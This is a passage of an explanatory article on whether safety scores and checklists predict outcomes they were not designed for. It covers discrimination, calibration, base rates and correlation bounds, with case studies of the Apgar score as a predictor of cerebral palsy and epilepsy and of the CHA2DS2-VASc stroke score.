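# Using safety scores and checklists to predict harms they were not built to detect

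## What it means to validate a score, and for which outcome

A safety score is a number that people calculate by a fixed rule from observations of a person, an organisation or an AI model, and read as a measure of danger or soundness. Midwives score newborn babies minutes after birth, police officers score the risk in violent households, factories report injury rates, and AI companies publish a model's test results before releasing it. Each of these numbers was first meant to measure or predict a particular event or condition. People later used many of them to predict other things, partly because the numbers were already available and familiar. Whether a score predicts a new outcome has to be tested with data, and statisticians and test theorists have developed fairly exact methods for doing so.

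A checklist is a fixed list of items to ask about or tick off, and adding up the ticks gives a score. A scorecard sets several scores or grades side by side, often with an overall grade. The original outcome of a score is the event or condition that its makers built and tested it to predict or describe. A new outcome is a different event or condition that someone later uses the score to predict. If an insurer used a heart attack score to forecast dementia, heart attacks would be the original outcome and dementia the new one.

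Many medical scores begin as a regression, a formula that weights each risk factor by how strongly it was associated with the outcome in a group of patients the researchers followed. The researchers then round the weights to whole numbers so that a doctor can add them up at the bedside. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* (Collins, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 78 articles from 2010 that tested 120 prediction models on new data. The developers of 62 of those models had presented them in simplified form, as rounded points or a count of risk factors, and only nine of these came with a table or plot that converted the total into a predicted risk. Users of the other 53 had a number of points and perhaps a label such as "medium risk", so they could easily forget which outcome the score was built to predict.

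### Ranking, predicted risk and fresh data

Suppose a hospital ward uses a ten-point score for the risk that a patient will fall during their stay. Of five patients, the two who fell had scores of 9 and 5, and the three who did not had scores of 7, 4 and 2. There are six ways to pair a patient who fell with one who did not, and the patient who fell has the higher score in five of them (all but 5 against 7). The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the fraction of pairs in which the patient who fell has the higher score, here five sixths or 0.83. It measures discrimination, which is how well a score ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

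The ward also needs to know how large the risk is. If the hospital's table attaches a 10% risk to a score of 5, then about 20 of every 200 patients with that score should fall. This agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency is called calibration. If 40 of the 200 fall, the table is wrong by a factor of two, but the AUC may be unchanged, because doubling every predicted risk doesn't change the order of the patients. Conversely, a ward that assigns every patient the ward's average risk will predict the right number of falls overall but have an AUC of 0.5.

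Both measures tend to look better than they should when they are computed on the same patients used to build the score. External validation means testing the unchanged score on data that played no part in building it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, which was fitted to 2,188 patients from the western United States and then tested on the other 38,642 patients in the same trial. The AUC was 0.81, and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted. However, the model overestimated risk for patients with a predicted risk above 20%, and above 30% the true risk was 5 to 30 percentage points lower than predicted. Riley and colleagues do not think this makes the model unusable, because a doctor is unlikely to treat a patient at very high risk differently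 from one at high risk. Between 5% and 10%, where the prediction is more likely to affect treatment, predicted and observed risks agreed very well. Whether a model is accurate enough therefore depends on the decision it will be used for, even when the outcome and dataset stay the same.

A score's AUC also depends on who tests it and on the people in the dataset. In the 2014 review by Collins and colleagues, the average AUC was 0.78 when a model's own developers ran the test and 0.72 when independent researchers did. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike, which made them harder to rank. An AUC therefore describes how a score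 performs in a particular group of people, and the same score can have a different AUC in another group.

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) object to the word "validated" because readers take it as a seal of approval. It may mean only that somebody ran a validation study, and the model may have performed badly in that study.

### Validity belongs to a use

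Researchers in educational testing hold a similar but more general view. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) says that researchers validate an interpretation or use of scores by judging "the plausibility of the claims based on the scores". On this view, no one can say whether a test is valid without knowing what it is for.

His procedure is to write the claim out as an argument, including every inference and assumption that leads from the raw observations to the conclusion, and then check whether the argument is complete and its steps believable. Suppose a doctor started using the ward's fall score to forecast death within a year. The argument would be roughly that nurses fill in the items in the same way, that the total is associated with falls, that patients who are prone to falls die sooner, that all of this holds on this ward and not only in the hospital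 where someone studied it, and that a doctor who acts on the forecast does more good than harm. An excellent AUC for falls supports the claim about falls but not the claims about death.

Kane also distinguishes what a score means from how people use it. Evidence for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use that relies on it. A use can also fail, for instance because its consequences are harmful, even though the interpretation remains valid. The ward could therefore justifiably drop the death forecast and keep the fall score.

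A related term, construct validity, refers to whether a score measures what its users say it measures. For example, an arithmetic test written in difficult prose may mostly measure reading ability. Construct validity helps a score predict an outcome but does not guarantee that it will. A sound measure of arithmetic may still predict poorly who will make a good accountant.

The 2014 joint standards of the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement also put interpretation and use at the centre of validity. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* nevertheless reports a concern that this principle has remained largely theoretical, and that most discussion has dealt with the uses test developers intended. Using a score to predict an outcome it was not built for therefore tends to get less study.

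### Rare outcomes and false alarms

An outcome's base rate, meaning how often it occurs in the group being scored, can make a borrowed forecast badly wrong even when everything else carries over. For example, a score that flags every case above a cut-off might have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. This means it flags 80% of the cases with the outcome and leaves 90% of the cases without it unflagged.

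If 10% of cases have the outcome, then out of every 1,000 cases, the score flags 80 of the 100 that have it and 90 of the 900 that don't. Of those 170 flags, 80 are correct, or 47%.

Now use the same flag for an outcome that affects 0.1% of cases, and grant, generously, that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Of 100,000 cases, 100 have the outcome and 80 of them get a flag, along with 9,990 of the 99,900 who do not have it. The flag is right 80 times in 10,070, or 0.8% of the time. With *p* for the base rate, the general formula is

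$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

The flag can still help an inspector decide which cases to look at first, because in both settings it multiplies the odds of the outcome by eight (80% divided by 10%). But at a base rate of 0.1%, anyone who takes drastic action on every flagged case will be wrong about 125 times for each time they are right. To make the flag right half the time at that base rate, with sensitivity still at 80%, its specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.92%.

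The AUC does not reflect any of this. It compares one case that has the outcome with one that does not, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. A flag that is right half the time and a flag that is almost always wrong can have the same AUC.

Base rates can differ a good deal even for one disease. In an ovarian tumour study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other hospitals. The imaginary flag above would be right 74% of the time at the specialist centres and 47% at the others. The difference in base rates is much larger between a common mishap and a rare catastrophe than between these hospitals.

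### What one correlation guarantees about another

Often nobody has compared the score with the new outcome directly. Instead, people know, perhaps from different studies, that the score correlates with the original outcome and that the original outcome correlates with the new one. These two findings don't imply that the score correlates with the new outcome, even weakly.

Correlation is a number between -1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line. Call the correlation between the score and the original outcome *r*₁, and the correlation between the original outcome and the new outcome *r*₂. Castro Sotos, Vanhoof and colleagues (2009), in *The Transitivity Misconception of Pearson’s Correlation Coefficient*, give the limits for the remaining correlation, *r*, between the score and the new outcome, and credit them to a 2001 paper by Langford,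 Schwertman and Owens:

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; r_1 r_2 + \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

With *r*₁ = 0.7 and *r*₂ = 0.5, both of them respectable by the standards of most social research, *r* can lie anywhere from -0.27 to 0.97. The two findings together do not even settle whether a high score is good news or bad. A few other combinations show how slowly the range closes:

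| Score with original outcome (*r*₁) | Original with new outcome (*r*₂) | Product | Possible range for score with new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | -0.82 to 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | -0.50 to 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | -0.27 to 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | -0.02 to 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.62 to 1.00 |

The correlation is sure to be positive only if *r*₁² + *r*₂² exceeds 1. If the two correlations are equal, each must be above about 0.71, which Castro Sotos and colleagues consider very rare in fields such as education.

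A short proof in *When is correlation transitive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes it clear where the slack comes from. Rescale all three quantities so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then split the score into a part that moves with the original outcome and a leftover that does not, and split the new outcome in the same way:

$$\text{score} = r_1 \cdot \text{original} + \sqrt{1-r_1^2}\cdot U, \qquad \text{new} = r_2 \cdot \text{original} + \sqrt{1-r_2^2}\cdot V$$

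Here *U* and *V* are the leftovers. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging gives *r*₁*r*₂ plus the square-root term times the correlation between *U* and *V*. The two known correlations don't restrict the correlation between *U* and *V*. When that correlation is 1, *r* is at the top of the range, and when it is −1, *r* is at the bottom.

Suppose a ward's fall score gives points to patients who get up and walk on their own, because patients who never leave bed seldom fall. Patients who can walk are also fitter, and fewer of them die. The points that help the score predict falls therefore make it worse at predicting deaths. This effect might be strong enough to make the correlation between the score and deaths negative, even if falls themselves shorten lives.

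If the leftovers are unrelated, the square-root term is zero and *r* is the product, 0.35 in the example. This is the natural guess when the score carries no information about the new outcome beyond what it carries about the original one, provided the relations between the quantities are linear. *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) shows that without linearity, even "no further information" does not guarantee the sign of the correlation. Linearity is guaranteed when the original outcome either happens or does not, because a straight line always fits through two points.

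*When is correlation transitive* adds an argument in favour of borrowing. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are held fixed, the third correlation, averaged over all possible arrangements of the three quantities, equals their product. So if nothing else is known, two positive correlations make a positive third one more likely than not. But the product shrinks quickly, and two correlations of 0.3 give an expected third correlation of only 0.09. It is also rare to know nothing else. Someone who knows why fall scores work and what kills patients on that ward can estimate the correlation better than the product does, and may have reason to expect a lower one.

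In real data, two measures can each correlate positively with a third without correlating positively with each other. In the film data that Moore published in 2006 as *Paradoxes in Film Ratings*, longer films tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.32) and more recent films tended to be longer (0.51), but the correlation between year and rating was -0.15. This last correlation is weak enough to be chance, so the safest reading is that the data show no detectable positive link between year and rating.

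When two outcomes are yes/no variables with different frequencies, their correlation cannot reach 1. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024), a paper on patterns of missing data, gives the formula for the maximum. Suppose that the original outcome affects 10% of cases, the new one affects 0.1%, and every case of the new outcome is also a case of the original. The link is as tight as it can be at those frequencies, but the correlation is only 0.095. This maximum can make the true range for *r* narrower than the formula above gives. It also means that a tiny correlation with a rare harm does not prove that the link is weak. In this example, knowing that a case has the original outcome raises the chance of the new one tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

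Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, asked how strong two correlations from separate studies must be to guarantee a third of a given strength. By the formula above, two equal correlations must each be at least about 0.87 to guarantee a third of 0.5. For most pairs of findings in practice, the only way to learn how a score relates to a new outcome is to record that outcome and check.

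### How outcomes drift

A score that has predicted an outcome well can become unreliable when the outcome changes. "Outcome drift" can mean a change in how often the outcome occurs, in how people define or measure it, or in which outcome they take the score to predict. It is useful to distinguish these changes because they have different remedies.

Drift in frequency is the best documented kind. EuroSCORE is a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8% while the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, perhaps partly because surgeons had become willing to operate on riskier patients. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so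 the model still ranked patients about as well as before. But by then a hospital with ordinary results could have claimed fewer than half the expected deaths. Models for kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals also kept ranking patients about equally well but increasingly overestimated risk between 2003 and 2012, as the condition fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions. A score can itself cause this kind of drift when doctors act on a high score and prevent the event it predicted.

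Recalibration, which adjusts the risk attached to each score value until it matches observed frequencies, can correct such errors, but researchers often don't do it. *Research inefficiencies in external validation studies* (Ban, Abel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 studies that tested the 1998 Framingham score, a well-known American score for coronary heart disease, on new populations. In 27 of them, the researchers concluded that the score performed poorly but left it unchanged, while in four they updated it. Seventeen studies gave no measure of calibration.

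A change in how an outcome is defined is harder to notice, because the outcome's name stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues note that the recorded frequency of delirium varied widely across 27 studies of delirium models because researchers identified the condition in different ways. They used rating scales, interviews, nurses' observations or old charts, and some checked once a day while others checked more often. Expert judgment also varies. When seven radiologists looked at 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52. A score may therefore do worse on new data because the outcome was measured differently, even if the patients are similar.

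When a score is used to predict a harm it was not built to detect, drift in purpose matters most. People may start to read the score as a sign of something else even while the frequency and definition of the original outcome stay the same. Kane allows for this, noting that interpretations and uses change as needs change, and that the evidence required for validation changes with them. The shift will not show up in the score's own records, since falls on the ward continue to match the predictions for falls. Recalibrating against the old outcome does not help, so someone has to collect data on the new one.

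Researchers fairly often test scores on altered outcomes. Of the 78 articles in the 2014 review by Collins and colleagues, 45 only tested existing models, and 17 of those 45 (38%) intentionally defined the outcome differently from the original. In another six, it was unclear whether the definition was the same. The review's examples are mild changes, such as diabetes established by patients' own reports or by a glucose test, or the same event at a different point in time, and the count does not separate these from changes to another disease. It also leaves out anyone who began to use a score for something else without testing it. Of the 78 articles, 53 did not report calibration, so their readers could learn at most whether a model still ranked patients by risk, not whether the risks it predicted were accurate.

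When the outcome changes even modestly, specialists treat whether a score still works as a new question. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a 2019 review that pooled tests of heart-risk scores, excluded studies that had tested the Framingham models on coronary disease and stroke combined, because the models were meant to predict coronary disease alone. Although stroke and coronary disease share many causes, the reviewers did not count success in predicting one outcome as evidence about the other.

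It is hard to test a score directly against a rare harm because there are so few cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite rules of thumb that require at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group, which for a rare harm is the group that has it. That takes a study of 1,000 to 2,000 people if the harm affects 10% of them, and 100,000 to 200,000 if it affects 0.1%. Almost half of the validation datasets in the 2014 review by Collins and colleagues contained fewer than 100 events.

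## The Apgar score as a predictor of disability

The Apgar score is a rating from 0 to 10 of a newborn's physical condition, given by a midwife, nurse or doctor minutes after birth. Its inventor wanted to compare methods of delivery and of pain relief for mothers. Researchers have since tested whether it predicts cerebral palsy, epilepsy, autism and the intelligence of army conscripts. National registers let them follow whole populations of children, so there is good data on how well the score predicts later health.

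### What Virginia Apgar proposed

Virginia Apgar, an anaesthetist at Columbia University, called for a simple grading of newborns in *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant* (1953). Doctors could use it to compare obstetric practices, kinds of pain relief and the effects of resuscitation. Earlier measures included the time to the first breath or first cry. But a baby whose mother had been heavily sedated might breathe once and then stop for minutes, and some babies left the delivery room without ever crying properly.

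She picked five signs that an observer could judge without getting in the way of the baby's care, and gave each of them 0, 1 or 2 points sixty seconds after birth. The rules have changed little since. Ehrenstein (2009), in *Association of Apgar scores with death and neurologic disability*, gives the modern version, roughly as follows:

| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | None | Under 100 beats a minute | 100 or more |
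| Breathing | None | Weak | Good, with crying |
| Muscle tone | Limp | Some bending of the limbs | Active movement |
| Response to stimulation | None | Grimace | Cries or pulls away |
| Colour | Blue or pale | Pink body, blue hands and feet | Pink all over |

Apgar thought heart rate was the most important sign and colour was "by far the most unsatisfactory", because all babies are bluish at birth and her observers argued about it.

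Most of Apgar's paper compares average scores. For example, 83 babies delivered by caesarean under spinal anaesthetic averaged 8.0 points, and 54 delivered under general anaesthetic averaged 5.0. She also checked the scores against deaths in the newborn period. Of the 65 babies with 0 to 2 points, 9 died (14%), compared with 2 of 182 with 3 to 7 points and 1 of 774 with 8 to 10. Ranking the babies by those three bands gives an excellent AUC of about 0.90, but this is based on 12 deaths, and Apgar chose the bands after seeing the data. The original outcomes were a baby's condition at birth and, more loosely, its survival over the next few weeks, and she reported nothing about disability in later childhood.

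Doctors later added a score at five minutes to judge how a baby had responded to resuscitation, and they keep scoring if the result stays low. They usually call 7 to 10 normal, 4 to 6 intermediate and 0 to 3 low. Researchers often combine the lower two bands, because only about 1% of babies in rich countries score below 7 at five minutes.

### How a low score came to stand for lack of oxygen

A baby who has been short of oxygen during birth may be limp, blue and not breathing, with a slow heartbeat, and will have a low score. In 1958 a second report by Apgar and her colleagues, on more than 15,000 babies, linked low scores with laboratory signs of asphyxia (a severe lack of oxygen). The score then became part of the diagnosis of asphyxia. Ehrenstein, Sørensen and colleagues (2006), in *Apgar score and hospitalization for epilepsy in childhood*, list a prolonged score below 4 as one component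 of that diagnosis. Since asphyxia can damage the brain, people readily came to read a low score as a warning of cerebral palsy, a lasting movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain.

Treating a low Apgar score as a sign of asphyxia, and therefore of later disability, relies on two weak links. In research that Ehrenstein reviews, only about 38% of babies born at term (37 weeks or later) with a score below 7 had markedly acidic blood in the umbilical cord, a possible sign of oxygen shortage. Prematurity, malformations and the mother's anaesthetic can also lower the score. Brain injury from lack of oxygen around birth accounts for only about 20% of cerebral palsy. A low score could still predict disability for other reasons, for instance by identifying babies who were already unwell in the womb, so researchers had to follow the children to find out how many developed disabilities.

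In 1981, Nelson and Ellenberg published a study of about 49,000 babies from twelve American teaching hospitals, with cerebral palsy recorded up to the age of seven. Among babies who weighed more than 2,500 grams, the background risk of cerebral palsy was 0.2%. The risk was 0.7% for those who scored below 4 at one minute, 4.7% if the score was still below 4 at ten minutes, 9.1% at fifteen and 57.1% at twenty. A score that stays very low for twenty minutes is a grave sign, but hardly any babies have one. For a score below 4 at five minutes, Ehrenstein gives the risk as 0.9% in one place and 4.7% in another. On either figure, at least 95% of those children did not develop cerebral palsy.

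### Large relative risks, mostly healthy children

A Norwegian study of about 235,000 babies born at term with a normal weight (Moster and colleagues, 2001) shows the arithmetic best. The table uses the rates that Ehrenstein reproduces for children who survived their first year. The numbers of cases are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Score at five minutes | Children | With cerebral palsy | Risk |
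|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 292 | 20 | 6.8% |
| 4–6 | 1,373 | 37 | 2.7% |
| 7–10 | 233,500 | 210 | 0.09% |

Moster and colleagues estimated that the risk of cerebral palsy was 81 times as high in the lowest score band as in the highest. Yet 272 of the 292 children in the lowest band (93%) did not have cerebral palsy. Of all 1,665 children who scored below 7, about 1,608 did not have it. Of the roughly 267 children who did, 210 (79%) had a normal score. A relative risk compares the rates in two groups but does not reflect the groups' sizes. The group with normal scores was 140 times as large as the other two combined, so it accounted for most of the cases despite its very low rate.

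In the same births, the score was clearly better at predicting the old outcome, death within four weeks, than the new one, cerebral palsy. The published death rates imply that babies with a score below 7 made up somewhat over 40% of those who died. They made up only about 21% of the children with cerebral palsy. When babies are ranked by the three score bands, the AUC is about 0.72 for death and 0.60 for cerebral palsy. The full scale would do somewhat better on both, because it separates scores of 9 and 10, which share a band here.

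An even larger share of epilepsy cases occurred in babies with normal scores. Ehrenstein, Sørensen and colleagues followed 131,853 babies from one Danish county for up to twelve years, and 815 were hospitalized with epilepsy. Only 27 of these were among the 1,323 babies who had scored below 7 at five minutes, so 97% of the cases had a normal score. After adjustment for birth weight, length of pregnancy and other factors, a low score was associated with 2.4 times the risk. Babies who scored below 4 were no more likely to develop epilepsy than those who scored 4 to 6, perhaps partly because 30% of the lower-scoring group died within a year. Early deaths make later disability harder to predict, because some of the children at highest risk die before they can be diagnosed.

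The largest relative risks come from Sweden. Persson, Razaz and colleagues (2018), in *Five and 10 minute Apgar scores and risks of cerebral palsy*, linked birth and hospital records for 1,213,470 babies born at term between 1999 and 2012, excluding twins and babies with malformations. By the end of 2012, 1,221 (0.1%) had been diagnosed with cerebral palsy and 3,975 (0.3%) with epilepsy. The researchers compared groups using hazard ratios, which measure how fast diagnoses accumulate and allow for differences in length of follow-up. Compared with babies who scored 10 at five minutes, those who scored 9 had a hazard ratio of 1.9 for cerebral palsy, and those who scored 0 had a ratio of 277.7. The ratio was 425.5 for a score of 3 at ten minutes. The ratios for epilepsy were much smaller, reaching 11.9 for a score of 0 at five minutes.

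NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, reports that 0.065% of the children who scored 10 had cerebral palsy, so a ratio of 1.9 means a risk of about 0.12%, or six extra cases in every 10,000 children. Even the ratio of 277.7, taken at face value, implies a risk of under one in five.

Most of the affected children probably scored a perfect 10. In *Association between Apgar scores of 7 to 9 and neonatal mortality*, Razaz, Cnattingius and Joseph (2019) used the same Swedish birth register with nearly the same exclusions, and counted about 1.03 million babies born between 1999 and 2012 who scored 10 at five minutes. If 0.065% of them had cerebral palsy, they account for about 670 of the 1,221 affected children, or 55%.

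Persson and colleagues call the raised risks at scores of 8 and 9 "highly noteworthy and worrisome", and argue that resuscitation teams should pay attention to them. In Karolinska Institutet's press release, *Apgar scores in neonates predict risk of CP and epilepsy*, Persson said that the absolute risks are still small. These positions are compatible, because a hospital that delivers thousands of babies a year can reasonably try to raise scores of 8 to 10, while the parents of one baby with an 8 have little reason to worry. However, the relative figure is repeated more readily than the absolute one. *Evaluation of Risk Factors for Epilepsy in Pediatric Patients with Cerebral Palsy*, a later clinical paper, cites the Swedish research as having "proved" that the risk rises 425.5-fold, though Karolinska had warned that an observational study could not settle whether the score and the disability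 were causally connected.

### The first month of life

The score better predicts outcomes closer to the one Apgar checked. Razaz and colleagues looked at 1,551,436 Swedish babies who scored in the normal range, and recorded deaths and illnesses in the first 28 days. The rate of breathing trouble differed even between babies with a 9 and a 10, a choice many doctors assume is arbitrary. Of babies with a 10 at five minutes, 0.8% had trouble breathing afterwards, against 4.2% with a 9 and 33.8% with a 7. The one-in-three chance at a 7 is high enough to act on for a single baby. Death was very rare throughout, at 189 of 1,373,314 babies with a 10 and 67 of 153,874 with a 9.

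Hong, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Five-minute Apgar score and risk of neonatal mortality*, followed 941,221 term births in Queensland, Australia, also for 28 days. Among babies born at 39 or 40 weeks, those who scored 0 or 1 had about 1,800 times the risk of death and 113 times the risk of severe neurological illness of those who scored 9 or 10. Some of the study's risk ratios are very imprecise. For death among babies born at 42 weeks or later, the ratio was 2,232, with a 95% confidence interval from 272 to 18,293.

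Here too, a low score misses most cases. Only 1,347 of the Queensland babies scored below 4, while 6,627 had a severe neurological illness, so at least 5,280 of the ill babies (80%) must have scored 4 or more. The neurological outcome is also partly circular, because Hong and colleagues counted any baby with a record of "birth asphyxia", which doctors may have diagnosed from the low score itself. Neither of these studies followed the babies beyond the first month, so their strong results are not direct evidence about disability at age five or fifteen.

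### Babies born very early

All the large ratios come from babies born at term. A baby born three months early is often limp and breathes weakly because its muscles and nerves are immature, so a low score is a weaker sign that something went wrong during the birth.

In *Apgar Score and Neurodevelopmental Outcomes at Age 5 Years*, Ehrhardt, Aubert and colleagues (2023) tested whether Apgar scores predicted IQ and movement skills at age five in 996 children born before 28 weeks in eleven European countries. Children who had scored 0 to 3 at five minutes averaged 10.4 IQ points below those who had scored 9 or 10. But the low scorers had also tended to be born earlier, and after the researchers adjusted for family circumstances, length of pregnancy, weight and similar factors, the gap shrank to 5.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Movement skills did not differ significantly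 even before these adjustments.

Ehrhardt and colleagues conclude that the score may have little value for long-term forecasts in this group. This is probably right as practical advice, because doctors already know how early a baby was born and the score added no detectable information beyond that. However, the study does not rule out an association. Only 49 of the children had scored 0 to 3, the researchers followed just 62% of the survivors, and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted gap ran from 13.7 points lower to 3.4 points higher.

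### Advice for one child and evidence about many

*The Apgar Score* (2015), a guideline from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, states that the score alone is not evidence of asphyxia, that it "does not predict individual neonatal mortality or neurologic outcome", and that nobody should use it for that purpose. It also recommends an expanded form on which staff record what resuscitation the baby was getting, because a 6 in a baby on a ventilator is not equivalent to a 6 in a baby breathing unaided. A 1996 version, titled *Use and Abuse of the Apgar Score*, had already warned against misusing the score.

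The sentence about mortality is too strong if taken literally. In an American study of about 150,000 births that Ehrenstein reviews, 24% of term babies with a score of 0 to 3 at five minutes died within four weeks, compared with 0.02% of those with a score of 7 to 10. A doctor who knew nothing else about a baby would learn a great deal from that score. The sentence about neurological outcome is more accurate, because the risks are much lower and doctors soon know a lot more about the baby. In a smaller Norwegian study, a low score followed by signs of abnormal brain function in the first days predicted problems with movement, attention and sight at school age. A low score without such signs predicted little, although the study included few such children.

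Not everyone accepts the restriction. Hassen, Chojenta and colleagues (2021), in *The Association between the Five-Minute Apgar Score and Neurodevelopmental Outcomes among Children*, argue that doctors may need to consider the score when they assess a child's development. In their sample of 809 Australian children, those who had scored 0 to 6 had 5.7 times the odds of a delay in gross motor skills, such as walking, compared with those who had scored 10. But the low-scoring group had only 15 children, the confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 27.8, and parents reported the delays on a questionnaire. This is weak evidence for changing a child's care. A cheap extra check-up would need less evidence than a prognosis or a decision to withhold treatment, and people disagree partly because they have different uses of the score in mind.

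The case for using the score in population research is much stronger. Random errors in individual scores largely cancel out when averaged over thousands of babies, and researchers can study whether events around birth affect the brain without identifying which children will be ill. Ehrenstein argues that the associations are consistent enough to suggest biological links between birth and later development, but that the absolute risks are too low to justify a forecast for any one infant.

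### The variable that is always in the record

Researchers often use the Apgar score partly because they nearly always have it. Persson and colleagues had complete scores at one and five minutes for 99% of the babies they wanted to study. Ehrenstein searched a medical database and found 1,070 English-language publications from about ten years that mentioned the score in the title or abstract.

For *How often is a low Apgar score the result of substandard care*, researchers in Stockholm needed to identify which babies in 74,539 births had been short of oxygen. The acid balance of the blood would have been a more direct measure, but hospitals had not always recorded it. The researchers therefore used an Apgar score below 7 at five minutes, explaining that it correlates well with asphyxia and is "nearly always registered". That choice is defensible in a study of care during labour, but some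 of the babies counted as asphyxia cases may not have had it.

A low Apgar score is also associated with disability in adulthood. In *Association of Apgar score at five minutes with long-term neurologic disability* (2009), Ehrenstein, Pedersen and colleagues matched the birth records of Danish men with the results of their army medical and intelligence tests. About 8% of the men with a low score had a neurological disease that led the army to reject them, compared with 1.3% of the others. The link with intelligence is much weaker. Across several studies, people with a low score averaged 1.2 to 1.8 IQ points lower, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

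Weak associations like this are to be expected, because low scores are more common among babies who are premature or small, or whose mothers are poor, smoke or are very young, and all of these factors can affect a child's later life. A researcher with a large enough register could probably find some correlation between the score and almost any outcome in adulthood. It is more useful to know how much the score adds to a prediction based on those other factors, which are usually recorded in the same register.

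### A nine in one country is a ten in another

Staff differ in how they assign Apgar scores. Razaz and colleagues cite an international comparison in which the share of babies scoring 10 at five minutes ranged from 8.8% in one country to 92.7% in another. Babies' health cannot plausibly differ that much, so most of the gap must come from how staff score. In the study by Ehrhardt and colleagues, where all the children were born before 28 weeks, 40 of the 52 Danish children had scored 9 or 10, compared with 1 of the 37 Estonian children.

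Differences like these limit how far the Swedish results apply in other countries. In Sweden, about 10% of the babies with normal scores had a 9 at five minutes, and a 9 was associated with nearly twice the hazard of cerebral palsy. Among the Australian children whom Hassen and colleagues studied, 76% had scored 9 and only 16% had scored 10. A score that three quarters of children share cannot identify a child at high risk, because even if every affected child had scored 9, the risk for that group would be only about a third above average. Before using the Swedish ratios, a hospital would have to find out what its staff mean by a 9 and then recalibrate the ratios against diagnoses made years later in the children it had scored.

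## The CHA2DS2-VASc stroke score as a predictor of other diseases and death

CHA2DS2-VASc is a score from 0 to 9 that doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. Blood can pool and clot in a heart that beats this way, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. A doctor can calculate the score in seconds from a patient's age, sex and medical history. As with the Apgar score, researchers have tested it on outcomes it was not built to predict, including heart attacks, kidney injury and death, often in patients whose heartbeat is regular.

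### Who should take an anticoagulant

The name is an acronym of the items, and each 2 marks an item worth two points.

| Letter | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| C | Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| H | Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 |
| A2 | Age 75 or over | 2 |
| D | Diabetes | 1 |
| S2 | Earlier stroke, mini-stroke or other blockage by a clot | 2 |
| V | Vascular disease, such as an earlier heart attack | 1 |
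| A | Age 65 to 74 | 1 |
| Sc | Sex category (female) | 1 |

A 70-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes therefore has 4 points.

The score helps doctors decide who should take an anticoagulant, a drug such as warfarin that makes blood clot less readily. Lip, Nieuwlaat and colleagues (2010), who introduced the score in *Refining clinical risk stratification for predicting stroke*, say that warfarin and similar drugs cut the risk of stroke by two thirds, and aspirin-like drugs by only 22%. But anticoagulants can cause serious bleeding, so doctors want to avoid giving them to patients who are very unlikely to have a stroke. Lip and colleagues classed 0 points as low risk, 1 as intermediate and 2 or more as high.

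Lip and colleagues created CHA2DS2-VASc by revising an existing British scheme in the light of earlier research, not by deriving the points from a regression. They then tested it on 1,084 patients from a European survey who were not taking anticoagulants. The original outcome was a stroke, or a clot that blocked an artery in the lungs or limbs, within one year. With patients sorted into three risk groups, the AUC was 0.606, slightly higher than for CHADS2, an older score that gives no points for sex, vascular disease or age 65 to 74. When Lip and colleagues put the risk factors into one regression, only female sex had a statistically significant association with the outcome.

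The score's main attraction was its low-risk group. None of the roughly 100 patients with 0 points had a stroke or other blockage, but with so few patients the true risk could still have been up to about 3%, so this was weak evidence that they could safely go without treatment. Stronger evidence came later from ATRIA, a much larger group of patients with atrial fibrillation. *A New Risk Scheme to Predict Ischemic Stroke and Other Thromboembolism* reports one event in 2,493 person-years among ATRIA patients with 0 points. The score's AUC in ATRIA was 0.70. The score is good at identifying a small group at very low risk and moderately good at ranking everyone else.

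### What else researchers have used it to predict

Researchers have tested CHA2DS2-VASc as a predictor of many other outcomes, including the severity of a stroke, the onset of atrial fibrillation itself, clots in the lungs and coronary disease. *Predictive value of CHA2DS2-VASc score in radial artery occlusion* tests it on blockages of the wrist artery through which doctors pass a catheter to the heart. Other researchers have used it or CHADS2 to predict kidney injury from the contrast dye that makes arteries visible on X-rays. In one of these studies, of 539 patients, CHADS2 was no less accurate than a score designed for that injury.

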